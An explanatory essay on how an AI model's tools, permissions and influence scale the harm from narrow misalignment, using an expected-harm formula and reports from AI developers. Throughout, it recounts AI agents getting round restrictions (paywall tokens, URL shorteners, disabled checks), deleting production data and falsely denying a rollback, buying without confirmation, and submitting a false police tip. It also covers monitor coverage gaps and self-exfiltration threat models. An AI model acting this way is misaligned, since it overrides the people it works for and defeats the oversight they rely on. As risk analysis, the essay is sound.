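# How an AI model's position and access change the stakes of narrow misalignment

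## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to act in ways that its developers and users would reject. The misalignment is narrow when it appears only in certain subjects or situations. How much harm a narrow misalignment can do depends partly on the flaw itself and partly on the job people give the model: which tools it can reach, what it may do with them, and who acts on its output.

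An AI model that meets a restriction may work around it instead of stopping to report it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts Claude's unintended actions into four categories in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). One category is working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. In one such case, as Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, Claude requested an access token and pulled Georgia vote totals from a dashboard that normally charges for its data. Claude did not access voter registration records, and Anthropic judges that the cases in all four categories had minimal real-world impact.

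A model can have the same tendency in very different jobs. In a chatbot, the tendency does almost no harm, because each response is a short text read by one person. For example, a shop tells the model to discuss only the shop's own products, but when a customer asks for a comparison with a rival, the model supplies one labelled as a hypothetical.

An agent is a model that takes actions through software as well as replying. It can do more damage if it has write access to a production system, the live system that a company's customers depend on. For example, if an automatic check blocks the agent's change, the agent might switch off the check and ship the change anyway. If the change is faulty, it can take down the service or delete data.

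A model that advises a ministry may have no tools. Suppose officials tell it to use only official statistics, but the statistics have a gap, and the model fills it from an excluded source without telling them. If a minister acts on the advice, the resulting harm can reach everyone the policy covers.

An agent directing experiments in a biology laboratory finds that a run is on hold until the biosafety officer approves it. The agent gets around the hold by filing the run under a protocol that has already been signed. The run could then expose a technician to a hazard, and that exposure can't be undone the way engineers can often undo damage to a database by restoring a backup.

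### A tendency is not an ability

A *disposition* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Testers measure it as a rate. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on and ran the test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The *incident rate*, the share of tasks in a given setting on which the model shows the disposition, was therefore about 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be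 anywhere from 11% to 35%.

Automated monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a much smaller figure. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's documentation for that model, monitors found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs). The two figures are compatible because they concern different models, one counts whole test runs while the other counts single outputs, and a hacking challenge is about the most likely place to catch a model getting past barriers. Neither is a general rate for Claude, because how often it works around restrictions depends on the kind of situation.

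*Narrow misalignment* is a disposition that developers and users would reject, confined to some subjects or situations in a model that otherwise behaves well. "Narrow" describes only where the behaviour appears, so the behaviour can still be severe. Mythos Preview is a fair example. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls it apparently the best-aligned model the company had released by April 2026, but adds that it sometimes took concerning actions to work around obstacles to finishing a task. Anthropic does not expect misalignment that appears only in some contexts to do significant harm at that level of capability. The main risk it sees is that the contexts that trigger the bad behaviour also happen to offer good opportunities for consequential action, which it considers rare but possible.

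A disposition is different from a capability. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensities, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) adopt this distinction in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research. Capabilities are what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. Propensities are what it tends to do in real deployment, with ordinary prompts and safety mechanisms in place. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which could write harmful content, as users showed by tricking it, but usually refused. Here, a disposition is a propensity tied to one kind of situation and given a number. For example, a model that is capable of switching off a deployment check might have a disposition to do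 so one time in a thousand when the check gets in its way.

The original scheme of Sharkey and colleagues is finer than the version Apollo repeats, and the extra detail is useful. They split capability three ways:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any access whatever.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now, with the access it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is absolutely capable of browsing and contextually incapable of it.
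- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever the system could do after using its present access to get more. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator.

For a model that works around restrictions, the reachable set is the main concern, because the model may extend its own access. A list of the access its operators originally granted can soon understate what it can do.

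### Access, authorisation and position

An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity that an AI system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a program that runs the code it writes. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way, such as reading a database without changing it. A system can have either without the other, which Stix and colleagues illustrate with a social media site. The system may be able to open the site and read posts but not be authorised to publish, or it may be authorised to publish but unable to do so until somebody connects it to the site.

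The term "permission" is ambiguous. Some permissions are enforced by software, so a system without the password cannot post. Others are only instructions, so the system can post but should not. A disposition to work around restrictions is easiest to act on in the second case, where the system has the affordance but not the permission. The Georgia dashboard seems to have been such a case, because Claude could get the token by requesting it, but no human had authorised it to do so.

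Operators can also grant an affordance without meaning to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had a connection, so an incident from January 2026 went undiscovered until at least August. Estimates of harm should therefore be based on the access a system actually has, whatever its operators believe they gave it.

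An operator can also take access away. Anthropic cut web access in all its internal tests after the workarounds of autumn 2026, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). Cutting access removes an affordance but does not by itself change the model's disposition.

A system's *deployment context* is what people use it for and the environment they use it in. The definition needs both parts. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transcribes archival documents for the military with one in active use for military targeting. The environment is the same, but they call only the second a high-stakes context.

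A *position* is a deployment context with the affordances, permissions and influence over decisions that come with it. Influence is the part that Apollo's vocabulary handles least well. The ministry's adviser has hardly any affordances in the everyday sense, yet it may matter more than an agent with a dozen tools, because people with power read what it writes and act on it. Sharkey and colleagues get part of the way by counting among a system's affordances the number of people it interacts with and how far it is integrated into other systems. That measures how many people a model reaches, which is different from how much depends on what they decide. For the four jobs above, a position might look like this:

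| Position | Affordances | Permissions | Influence over decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | Text replies | Answer on the operator's chosen topics | One customer's choices |
| Production agent | Running code, writing to live systems | Ship changes that pass the checks | Slight; it mostly acts directly |
| Ministry adviser | Text, perhaps internal documents | Draft advice from approved sources | Ministers and senior officials |
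| Laboratory agent | Scheduling software, instruments | Run approved protocols | Researchers who rely on the results |

Other writers use some of these words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) uses "capability" to mean the actions an agent can carry out on its own with the tools it has, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capability. Khoo, Foo and Lee also count the model, its instructions and its access controls as affordances. A system with "more capabilities" in their sense may be the same model with more tools attached.

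### Where the idea comes from

Early work on evaluating dangerous models treated position as a side issue. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues focused on whether a model has dangerous capabilities and the propensity to use them for harm. They accepted that the risk of particular domains also needs assessing, but left that to others. Their appendix, though, lists nine variables that change a deployment's risk and that a developer can adjust after seeing test results.

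One variable is scale, which covers how many people use the model, how many copies run at once, and how many applications rely on it. Autonomy covers whether the system carries out tasks or only answers queries, how long its chains of action run, and whether it can invent new types of action. Depth of access is whether users can use all of the model's capabilities or retrain it themselves. Oversight is how closely the provider monitors the outputs and whether filters can block some of them automatically. The remaining variables are tool use, bans on certain high-stakes applications, the model's generality, its ability to plan across many users' conversations at once, and adjustments to the model.

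The list mixes different kinds of things. Tool use is an affordance, and a ban on certain applications rules out whole deployment contexts. Greater scale creates more occasions for a disposition to show itself. Oversight affects the fraction of the potential harm that review, monitoring and repair fail to prevent, which we can call the *unmitigated share*. Adjusting the model is separate from changing its position, since a smaller or retrained model may have different dispositions. Shevlane and colleagues also thought that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model might pose extreme risks even in a restricted and scaled-back deployment.

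Sharkey and colleagues made access central to their account of risk. Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones, so the potential harm can grow even when the model itself hasn't changed. They concluded that decisions to expand a system's affordances should be audited. In their view, the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only as an imperfect proxy for how much access the model has.

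Stix and colleagues then built a framework on deployment context, affordances and permissions. Their subject was loss of control, broadly the situation in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and they looked at access for a largely practical reason. They found no agreement among researchers about which capabilities and propensities could cause loss of control, or at what threshold. Whoever deploys a system can limit its access without settling that question, so they recommend granting only what the task requires. Dispositions still matter in their account, where misalignment and malfunction are the two catalysts of disaster. They also concede that future systems might persuade people to grant more access, or might get around the limits unaided. Getting around the limits would be the same tendency as in the four examples, directed at the framework's own restrictions.

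### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that position matters can mean two things. The weak thesis is that the same disposition can do very different amounts of harm in different positions. Stix and colleagues make a similar claim about high-stakes contexts, which they say include critical infrastructure, parts of military work and AI research. They argue that a malfunction is likely to have more severe consequences in these contexts, though it is not necessarily more likely to happen.

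Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview also shows that a model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still pose more risk. The company thought the model was better aligned than earlier ones, yet rated its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic describes the model as significantly more capable and notes that people used it with more autonomy. Because capability and position changed together, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed to the higher risk.

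So far, the large differences between the four positions rest mostly on reasoning about what could happen. A coding agent has wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, but Stix and colleagues class that as a "deviation", easy to contain and below the loss of roughly $1.4 billion that they use to mark an event of national importance.

The strong thesis is that position-based assessments should replace domain rankings when setting priorities. A *domain ranking* groups kinds of misalignment by subject area, such as honesty, resources or the model's own training, and ranks the areas by how much harm each could do. A *position-based assessment* estimates how much harm a given disposition would do in a given position.

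The strong thesis does not follow from the weak one. Suppose that moving a model from a chatbot to a production system made every one of its bad dispositions a thousand times more harmful. The stakes would be much higher, but the ranking of those dispositions would stay the same. The ranking fails only if the order changes with the model's position. For example, a habit of shading the truth might be worse than a habit of grabbing extra computing power when the model works in the ministry, but less bad when it works in the data centre. Replacing the ranking with something better also requires that people can carry out position-based assessments with reasonable effort.

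## How expected harm is calculated

A position-based assessment has to turn a disposition and a position into an estimate of harm. The simplest way starts with counting. If an agent carries out 100,000 tasks a year and works around a restriction on one task in a thousand, its operator should expect about 100 incidents a year. Multiplying those by the average loss an incident would cause if nobody stepped in gives the potential harm. Some of that harm never happens, because a reviewer rejects the change, a monitor stops the agent or an engineer restores a backup. The last step is therefore to multiply by the unmitigated share:

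*Expected harm = number of tasks × incident rate × loss per incident × unmitigated share*

An operator who uses a model for several kinds of task calculates the expected harm for each kind and adds up the results. Expected harm is a statistical average over many repetitions of the same year, and the harm in any single year may be quite different.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model works around restrictions on 0.1% of its tasks, whatever job it has. Holding this rate fixed isolates the effect of the model's position, though a real model's rate may well change with its access. The figures in this example are invented.

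| Position | Tasks a year | Incidents at 0.1% | Loss per incident | Unmitigated share | Expected harm a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $1 | 100% | $1,000 |
| Coding agent in a test environment | 100,000 | 100 | $100 | 10% | $1,000 |
| Same agent on a production database | 100,000 | 100 | $50,000 | 10% | $500,000 |

The chatbot and the test-environment agent have the same expected harm because the chatbot has ten times as many incidents and nobody catches any of them, but each one costs only a dollar. Moving the coding agent to the production database changes only the loss per incident, and expected harm goes up 500-fold. To get back to $1,000 by retraining alone, the developer would have to cut the incident rate from one task in 1,000 to one in 500,000, which is one incident every five years at this workload. With oversight alone, the operator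 would have to cut the share of incidents that go unmitigated from 10% to 0.02%.

A company running all three would expect to lose $502,000 a year. The database agent accounts for more than 99% of that, though it does only a twelfth of the tasks. If the company averaged each factor across all its tasks before multiplying, it would get an average loss of about $4,200, an average unmitigated share of 85%, and a total of about $4.3 million, more than eight times the correct figure. Nobody checks the chatbot's many conversations, which raises the average unmitigated share, and this method applies that average to the expensive database incidents. With other numbers, the same method could miss most of the harm.

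The formula also helps explain why a better-aligned model can carry more risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives three reasons for Claude Mythos Preview. A more capable model does more harm when it acts badly, which raises the loss per incident. It also picks methods that are harder for people to follow, and people have an incentive to supervise it less, both of which raise the unmitigated share. If a new model halved the incident rate but tripled the loss per incident and doubled the unmitigated share, expected harm would triple.

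### What evidence each factor needs

The *number of tasks* is the easiest factor to find if the usage logs are complete, but even an AI developer's logs may have gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the Anthropic document of that name, describes a case where Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the deletion, and until then a count based on its logs would have missed them.

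Calculating the *incident rate* requires counting opportunities as well as incidents. After finding four cases of unauthorised access during hacking tests, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as severe. Across all 481 million transcripts, the rate is about one incident in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet. Counting only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts gives a rate of about one in 2.3 million.

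At the other extreme, a model acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of 122 runs (8%) of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, which tested several models. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate was about 21%. An operator needs a rate measured on the model it is using, on tasks similar to those the model will do in its position. Anthropic similarly advises caution with the frequencies from its own alignment audits, because the auditors were deliberately searching for interesting failures.

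It also matters whether an "incident" is an attempt or a success. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a secondary account of Anthropic's testing, gives a rate of 0.3%, counting attempts, for the final version of the model on a test of destructive actions in production. Anyone who uses that rate in the formula has to average the loss over all attempts, including the failed ones that caused no loss.

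A database operator can estimate the *loss per incident* from records of past outages, repair time and customers' claims. Injuries and bad policy decisions are harder to measure, because the assessor must either keep them in separate units or openly put a price on them. Some incidents cause no visible loss for an incident log to record, but make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes such a case, in which a model sabotages the work of a powerful organisation and so raises the chance of a global catastrophe. Anthropic reasons that if the chance rises by half, the expected harm of the sabotage is about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. With an invented baseline of 2%, the chance would rise to 3%, and the expected loss would be 1% of the catastrophe's total harm.

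The *unmitigated share* depends on what fraction of actions a safeguard checks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of Anthropic's internal monitors checked 25% of the impactful actions that models took through common coding-agent software, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A monitor that samples 0.2% of actions at random has a 99.8% chance of missing any one harmful action. It has an 18% chance of sampling at least one of 100 such actions, and an 86% chance of sampling at least one of 1,000. At 25% coverage, the chance of sampling at least one exceeds 50% after three harmful actions. These figures are upper limits on detection, since a monitor can sample a harmful action and fail to recognise it.

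Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled them also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An estimate of the unmitigated share based on the classifiers' test results would still have been wrong for those eleven months. The risk in this case was human misuse, but the same error can occur when estimating harm from misalignment.

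### Anthropic's version of the calculation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies a similar multiplication to catastrophic harm. Its chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings treats risk as the total expected, unmitigated catastrophic harm from misaligned computations. This excludes the example above, because a half-million-dollar loss caused by a database agent is not catastrophic.

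The definition of misalignment is unusual. As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relates, Anthropic treats misalignment as a hidden property of one particular computation that a model performs in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

- A reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.
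- It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

Nobody needs to be able to observe the computation. A model that schemes while producing a harmless-looking answer still meets the definition.

This fits narrow misalignment well, because the same model can be aligned in one context and misaligned in another. It fits less well with an incident rate, because a count of incidents will miss scheming that leaves no trace and will include honest mistakes, which Anthropic's August definition excludes. The February report was broader and counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat.

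Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, though the company lacks the monitoring records to confirm this. If so, the August calculation no longer counts the incident because the harm was unintentional, even though the loss is the same size. Mowshowitz considers the focus on intentional harm too narrow, and points to recent failures at OpenAI in which most of the harm was incidental. An operator estimating the harm a model could do in a given position should probably count mistakes too, but record them separately, since better values won't fix them.

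Anthropic then divides the risk according to what it knows about the misalignment. *Known* misalignment is a form and degree that the company has reason to think exists. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that testers could plausibly miss it. This gives three categories, and Anthropic factors the risk from each into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. The company's main claims then line up with the factors like this:

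| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm given occurrence | Fraction unmitigated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Already observed | Low | Mitigation likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate headline claim | Mitigation somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Combined with harm | Low, once combined with probability | Mitigation likely |

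Separate claims cover misalignment that somebody has engineered on purpose and routes to harm that Anthropic hasn't listed.

The main difference from the four-factor formula is in the first column. The four-factor formula assumes that the disposition exists and uses the rate at which it shows. Anthropic also has to account for flaws the model may not have, so it starts with the probability that the model has the flaw. The number of tasks, the incident rate and the loss per incident all fall under "expected harm given occurrence", so that term includes most of the effect of a model's position.

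In February, Anthropic had described the threat by its magnitude and likelihood, and had covered its safeguards in a separate section. Dangerous goals and weak oversight both raised the likelihood. Including mitigation in the calculation makes it easier to see whether an estimate is low because the model rarely misbehaves or because people would catch the misbehavior.

A tendency to work around restrictions belongs in the "known" row, while narrow flaws that nobody has found yet belong in the "context-dependent" row, which has the least evidence. Anthropic is less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment than in its claim about pervasive misalignment, and Mowshowitz finds the supporting arguments weak and mostly based on the company's experience. Mowshowitz also doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is very reassuring, since the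 misalignment could be triggered in a context where the model has a lot to gain.

### Terms that nobody can measure

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that these equations are accounting identities. They are true by definition, because every risk must come from misalignment that is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent, but it isn't obvious that they help. Mowshowitz writes that one can sum the expected harm of every computation in the abstract without knowing how to do it in practice or what to do with the answer, and that splitting a risk into three factors is fine "if you could measure these things".

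The expected harm from unknown misalignment probably can't be calculated as a number, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws there are. Anthropic uses terms such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, and these can't be multiplied to produce a quantity.

Even so, an identity with unmeasured terms can show which term an argument depends on. For example, Mowshowitz criticizes the "pervasive" row by arguing that if nobody had detected a model's pervasive misalignment, nobody would be likely to have mitigated it either. If that is right, most of the protection from the last column is lost. The estimate for the row then depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, so further testing should focus on that claim.

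Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, with safeguards and alignment training contributing less. In the identity, limited capabilities largely affect how much harm a misaligned model could do. This reason for low risk will therefore weaken as models become more capable, even if their dispositions and safeguards stay the same.

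The columns can also mislead, because several of them may depend on the same assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight the company relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose the assumption has a 10% chance of failing. If it holds, there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw exists, and 1% of the flaw's harm would go unmitigated. If it fails, both figures are 50%. Each factor then averages 5.9%, and multiplying the two averages gives about 0.35% of the potential harm. The correct figure is about 2.5%, seven times higher, because both factors are high when the assumption fails.

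The objection is much weaker for a known disposition in an ordinary job. A company can count its coding agent's tasks, sample them for workarounds and look up what past outages cost. Those estimates may be off by a factor of two or three, which is tolerable when expected harm differs between positions by a factor of 500.

### Rare and irreversible losses

An accurate expected value can still leave out what people most need to know. In the database example, suppose reviewers catch nine in ten incidents and the rest do their full damage. If every loss is about $50,000, the company has around ten damaging incidents a year. In roughly 19 years out of 20, it will have between 5 and 16, costing $250,000 to $800,000 in total. The company can budget for that and learn from each case.

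Now suppose that almost all of those uncaught incidents cost nothing, but one in 100,000 costs $5 billion. The average loss is still $50,000, and expected harm is still $500,000 a year. But the company will almost certainly lose nothing this decade, and it may not survive a $5 billion loss if one occurs.

Experience is a poor guide to the second case. With ten uncaught incidents a year, the annual chance of the $5 billion loss is one in 10,000. If the true chance were one in 100, expected harm would be $50 million a year, but the company would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without the loss. It therefore can't use a clean record to tell a tolerable risk from one a hundred times larger. An assessment should give both the expected harm and the probability of a loss too large for the organisation to absorb.

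The unmitigated share reflects both prevention and repair, but irreversible losses can't be repaired. The 10% in the database example could mean that reviewers stop half of the potential damage and backups restore 80% of the rest. Without the backups, the unmitigated share would be 50% and expected harm would be $2.5 million. No backup can undo a technician's exposure to a pathogen, so an unmitigated share estimated from software work would be far too low for a biology laboratory.

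Monitoring also has more time to work when harm can be repaired. Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. For reversible ones, it argues roughly that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, so monitors would catch at least one attempt and staff could then step in. Under that argument, even a monitor with low coverage is useful because it has many chances to catch an attempt. It is much less useful when a single success does permanent damage, because a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards may find the relevant one too late.

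The main irreversible threats Anthropic considers are a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model running undetected inside the company. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch and contain both. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and he rejects the argument that the harm would be contained if one escaped.

Averaging losses also treats good years as making up for bad ones. That works for a company that occasionally loses $50,000, but not for a loss that ends the company or kills someone. Assessors can keep irreversible losses out of the dollar total, report their yearly probability separately, and set a ceiling on it. Lower losses from chatbot errors could then never offset a higher chance of infecting a technician.

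## Tools and permissions

In the invented database example, moving a coding agent from a test environment to production raised expected harm 500-fold. The model stayed the same, and the increase came from what the agent could reach and change. A language model only produces text, which does damage when other software or people act on it.

Suppose an online shop tells a coding agent to speed up a slow page without touching customer records. The agent finds that old orders are slowing the page and decides to delete them despite the instruction. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The software around the model runs the tool, which sends a delete command to the shop's database. The database checks the agent's credential (a password, key or access token), finds that it allows deletion, and removes the orders. Minutes later, the billing system can't find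 those orders and starts rejecting refunds.

The damage from an agent's bad choice depends on the tool it uses, the credential it holds and the other systems that rely on the one it changed. Operators can increase or reduce the damage at each of these points.

### From a choice to damage

A bad choice can do more harm when the agent takes many steps before anyone looks. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of organisations deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Operators can also make an agent ask for confirmation before consequential actions. Confirmation works best when it is rare. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, the reviewer sees about one harmful request per working week, and is probably approving out of habit by the time it appears.

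Software can do some of this checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of test environments. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that face an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

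The most important question about a tool is whether it can change anything. An agent that can only read a database of orders can't delete them, whatever it decides. Read access still carries risk, because an agent that can read private records and also send email can leak them, and a leak can't be undone.

How general a tool is also matters. A narrow tool, such as one that issues refunds of up to $50, has few possible effects, and the operator can check them in advance. A web browser or command line has too many to check this way, and blocking one way of doing something leaves others open. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had used URL shorteners, which give web addresses shorter aliases, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

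A recent backup would make the deleted orders easy to restore, but it doesn't help with a bank transfer or an email to every customer. Delaying those actions can help. For example, holding large payments for an hour gives somebody a chance to cancel them.

The usual rule for credentials is *least privilege*, which means an account should hold only the permissions its task requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces the rule to the 1970s. The shop's agent would have an account that can read orders and edit the page's code, and its delete command would produce an error message. Unlike an instruction, a limit in the credential holds even when the model is inclined to ignore it. Agents often end up with far more access than they need, because the easiest way to set one up is to let it use its owner's login. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to its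 most sensitive systems, and it tells outside testers to keep access keys out of the environment the model works in.

After the database accepts the command, the damage depends on how tightly other systems are coupled to it. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving people little time to step in. If the shop keeps a live copy of its database on a second server, the deletion may reach the copy within seconds, so the shop still needs a separate backup. Engineers can loosen the coupling by trying a change on a few servers first. They can also block outgoing traffic by default and make internal services verify each other's identity, as Anthropic has done.

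Agents can also be coupled through a shared model. Stein points out that an alignment failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, so one bad update could cause failures in many organisations at once. The expected-harm formula can miss this because the incident count is the same whether a hundred incidents happen over a year or in one afternoon. But a repair team that copes with two incidents a week will be overwhelmed by a hundred in an afternoon, and the unmitigated share will rise.

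Blocking any step in the chain stops that action, but a model that works around restrictions may try again. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past every safeguard, independently of the others. An agent that makes 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, and one that makes 700 has about a 50% chance. This is a good reason to end the task after a blocked attempt, as Anthropic's classifier does, instead of returning an error and letting the agent continue.

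### Which tools agents have

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting models to tools. The tools come from 19,388 packages, called servers.

Stein had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the tools by what they let an agent do:

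- *Perception tools* read data, for example by searching the internet or querying a database.
- *Reasoning tools* analyse data or ideas, as calculators and planning aids do.
- *Action tools* change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

Stein scored the stakes of each tool by matching it to a work task, and the task to an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. O\*NET surveys workers on how much their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100. A tool counts as high-stakes if the matching occupation scores above 75, medium-stakes from 50 to 75, and low-stakes below 50.

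Over the 16 months, action tools, which can change things, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, Stein's measure of use. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so users are picking them disproportionately. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds, whose effects are the hardest to list in advance, went from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of action tools.

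Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more high-stakes action tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The biggest limitation is that downloads count installations rather than calls. An agent might use an installed tool a million times or never. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A popular server with 30 action tools therefore raises the action share even if its users only call one tool that reads data. The figures also leave out private tools and many of the connectors built into chatbots, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers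 are trying out. As a check, Stein looked at Smithery, a registry that records uses, where software's share was about 80%, compared with 90% in the download data.

I think the rise to 65% is good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to change things. It is much weaker evidence of how many actions agents take, so we can't use it as the number of tasks in the expected-harm formula.

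The stakes scores have a different weakness. They are based on occupations, so they are closer to a ranking of subject areas than to an assessment of a model's position. They can overstate the stakes, because Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The scores can also understate the stakes. A tool for editing files counts as medium-stakes because systems administrators score in the middle, but used on the wrong server it could take down a company.

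### Cases where access made the difference

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the production database, including records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but this was wrong, and he recovered the data. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the production database. Replit afterwards moved to separate development and production databases automatically, so that the limit would not depend on the agent following an instruction.

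In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including fees, without asking him first, even though OpenAI had designed it to get confirmation before purchases. A chatbot with the same tendency to overstep would have recommended some expensive eggs. Operator could spend the money because it had access to a grocery account with a payment card on file, and the shop had no way to know that Fowler hadn't agreed.

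To study broad access, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up agents in February 2026 with email accounts, chat, persistent memory, unrestricted use of a command line and the ability to edit their own operating instructions (*Agents of Chaos*). They invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks, and the participants found at least ten significant security breaches.

In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret and later pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it looked for alternatives and proposed resetting its whole local email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, then approved again when the agent asked a second time. The agent did the reset and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

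Two of the usual safeguards failed here. The agent asked for confirmation twice, but it asked someone with no authority over the account. Withholding the delete tool while leaving the command line open made things worse, because the delete tool would have removed only one message. Operators who remove some of an agent's tools need to check what the remaining ones can do.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, and their results can't provide an estimate. Their participants were looking for failures, and the set-up did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the agent software they used. The agents ran on isolated machines, which limited the damage. The study shows that these failures can happen with current tools, which is enough to justify checking for them.

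Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure concerned real websites, some run by US government agencies. Besides the incidents involving URL shorteners and data behind a token or fee, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these submissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip indicating that it might have information about a case.

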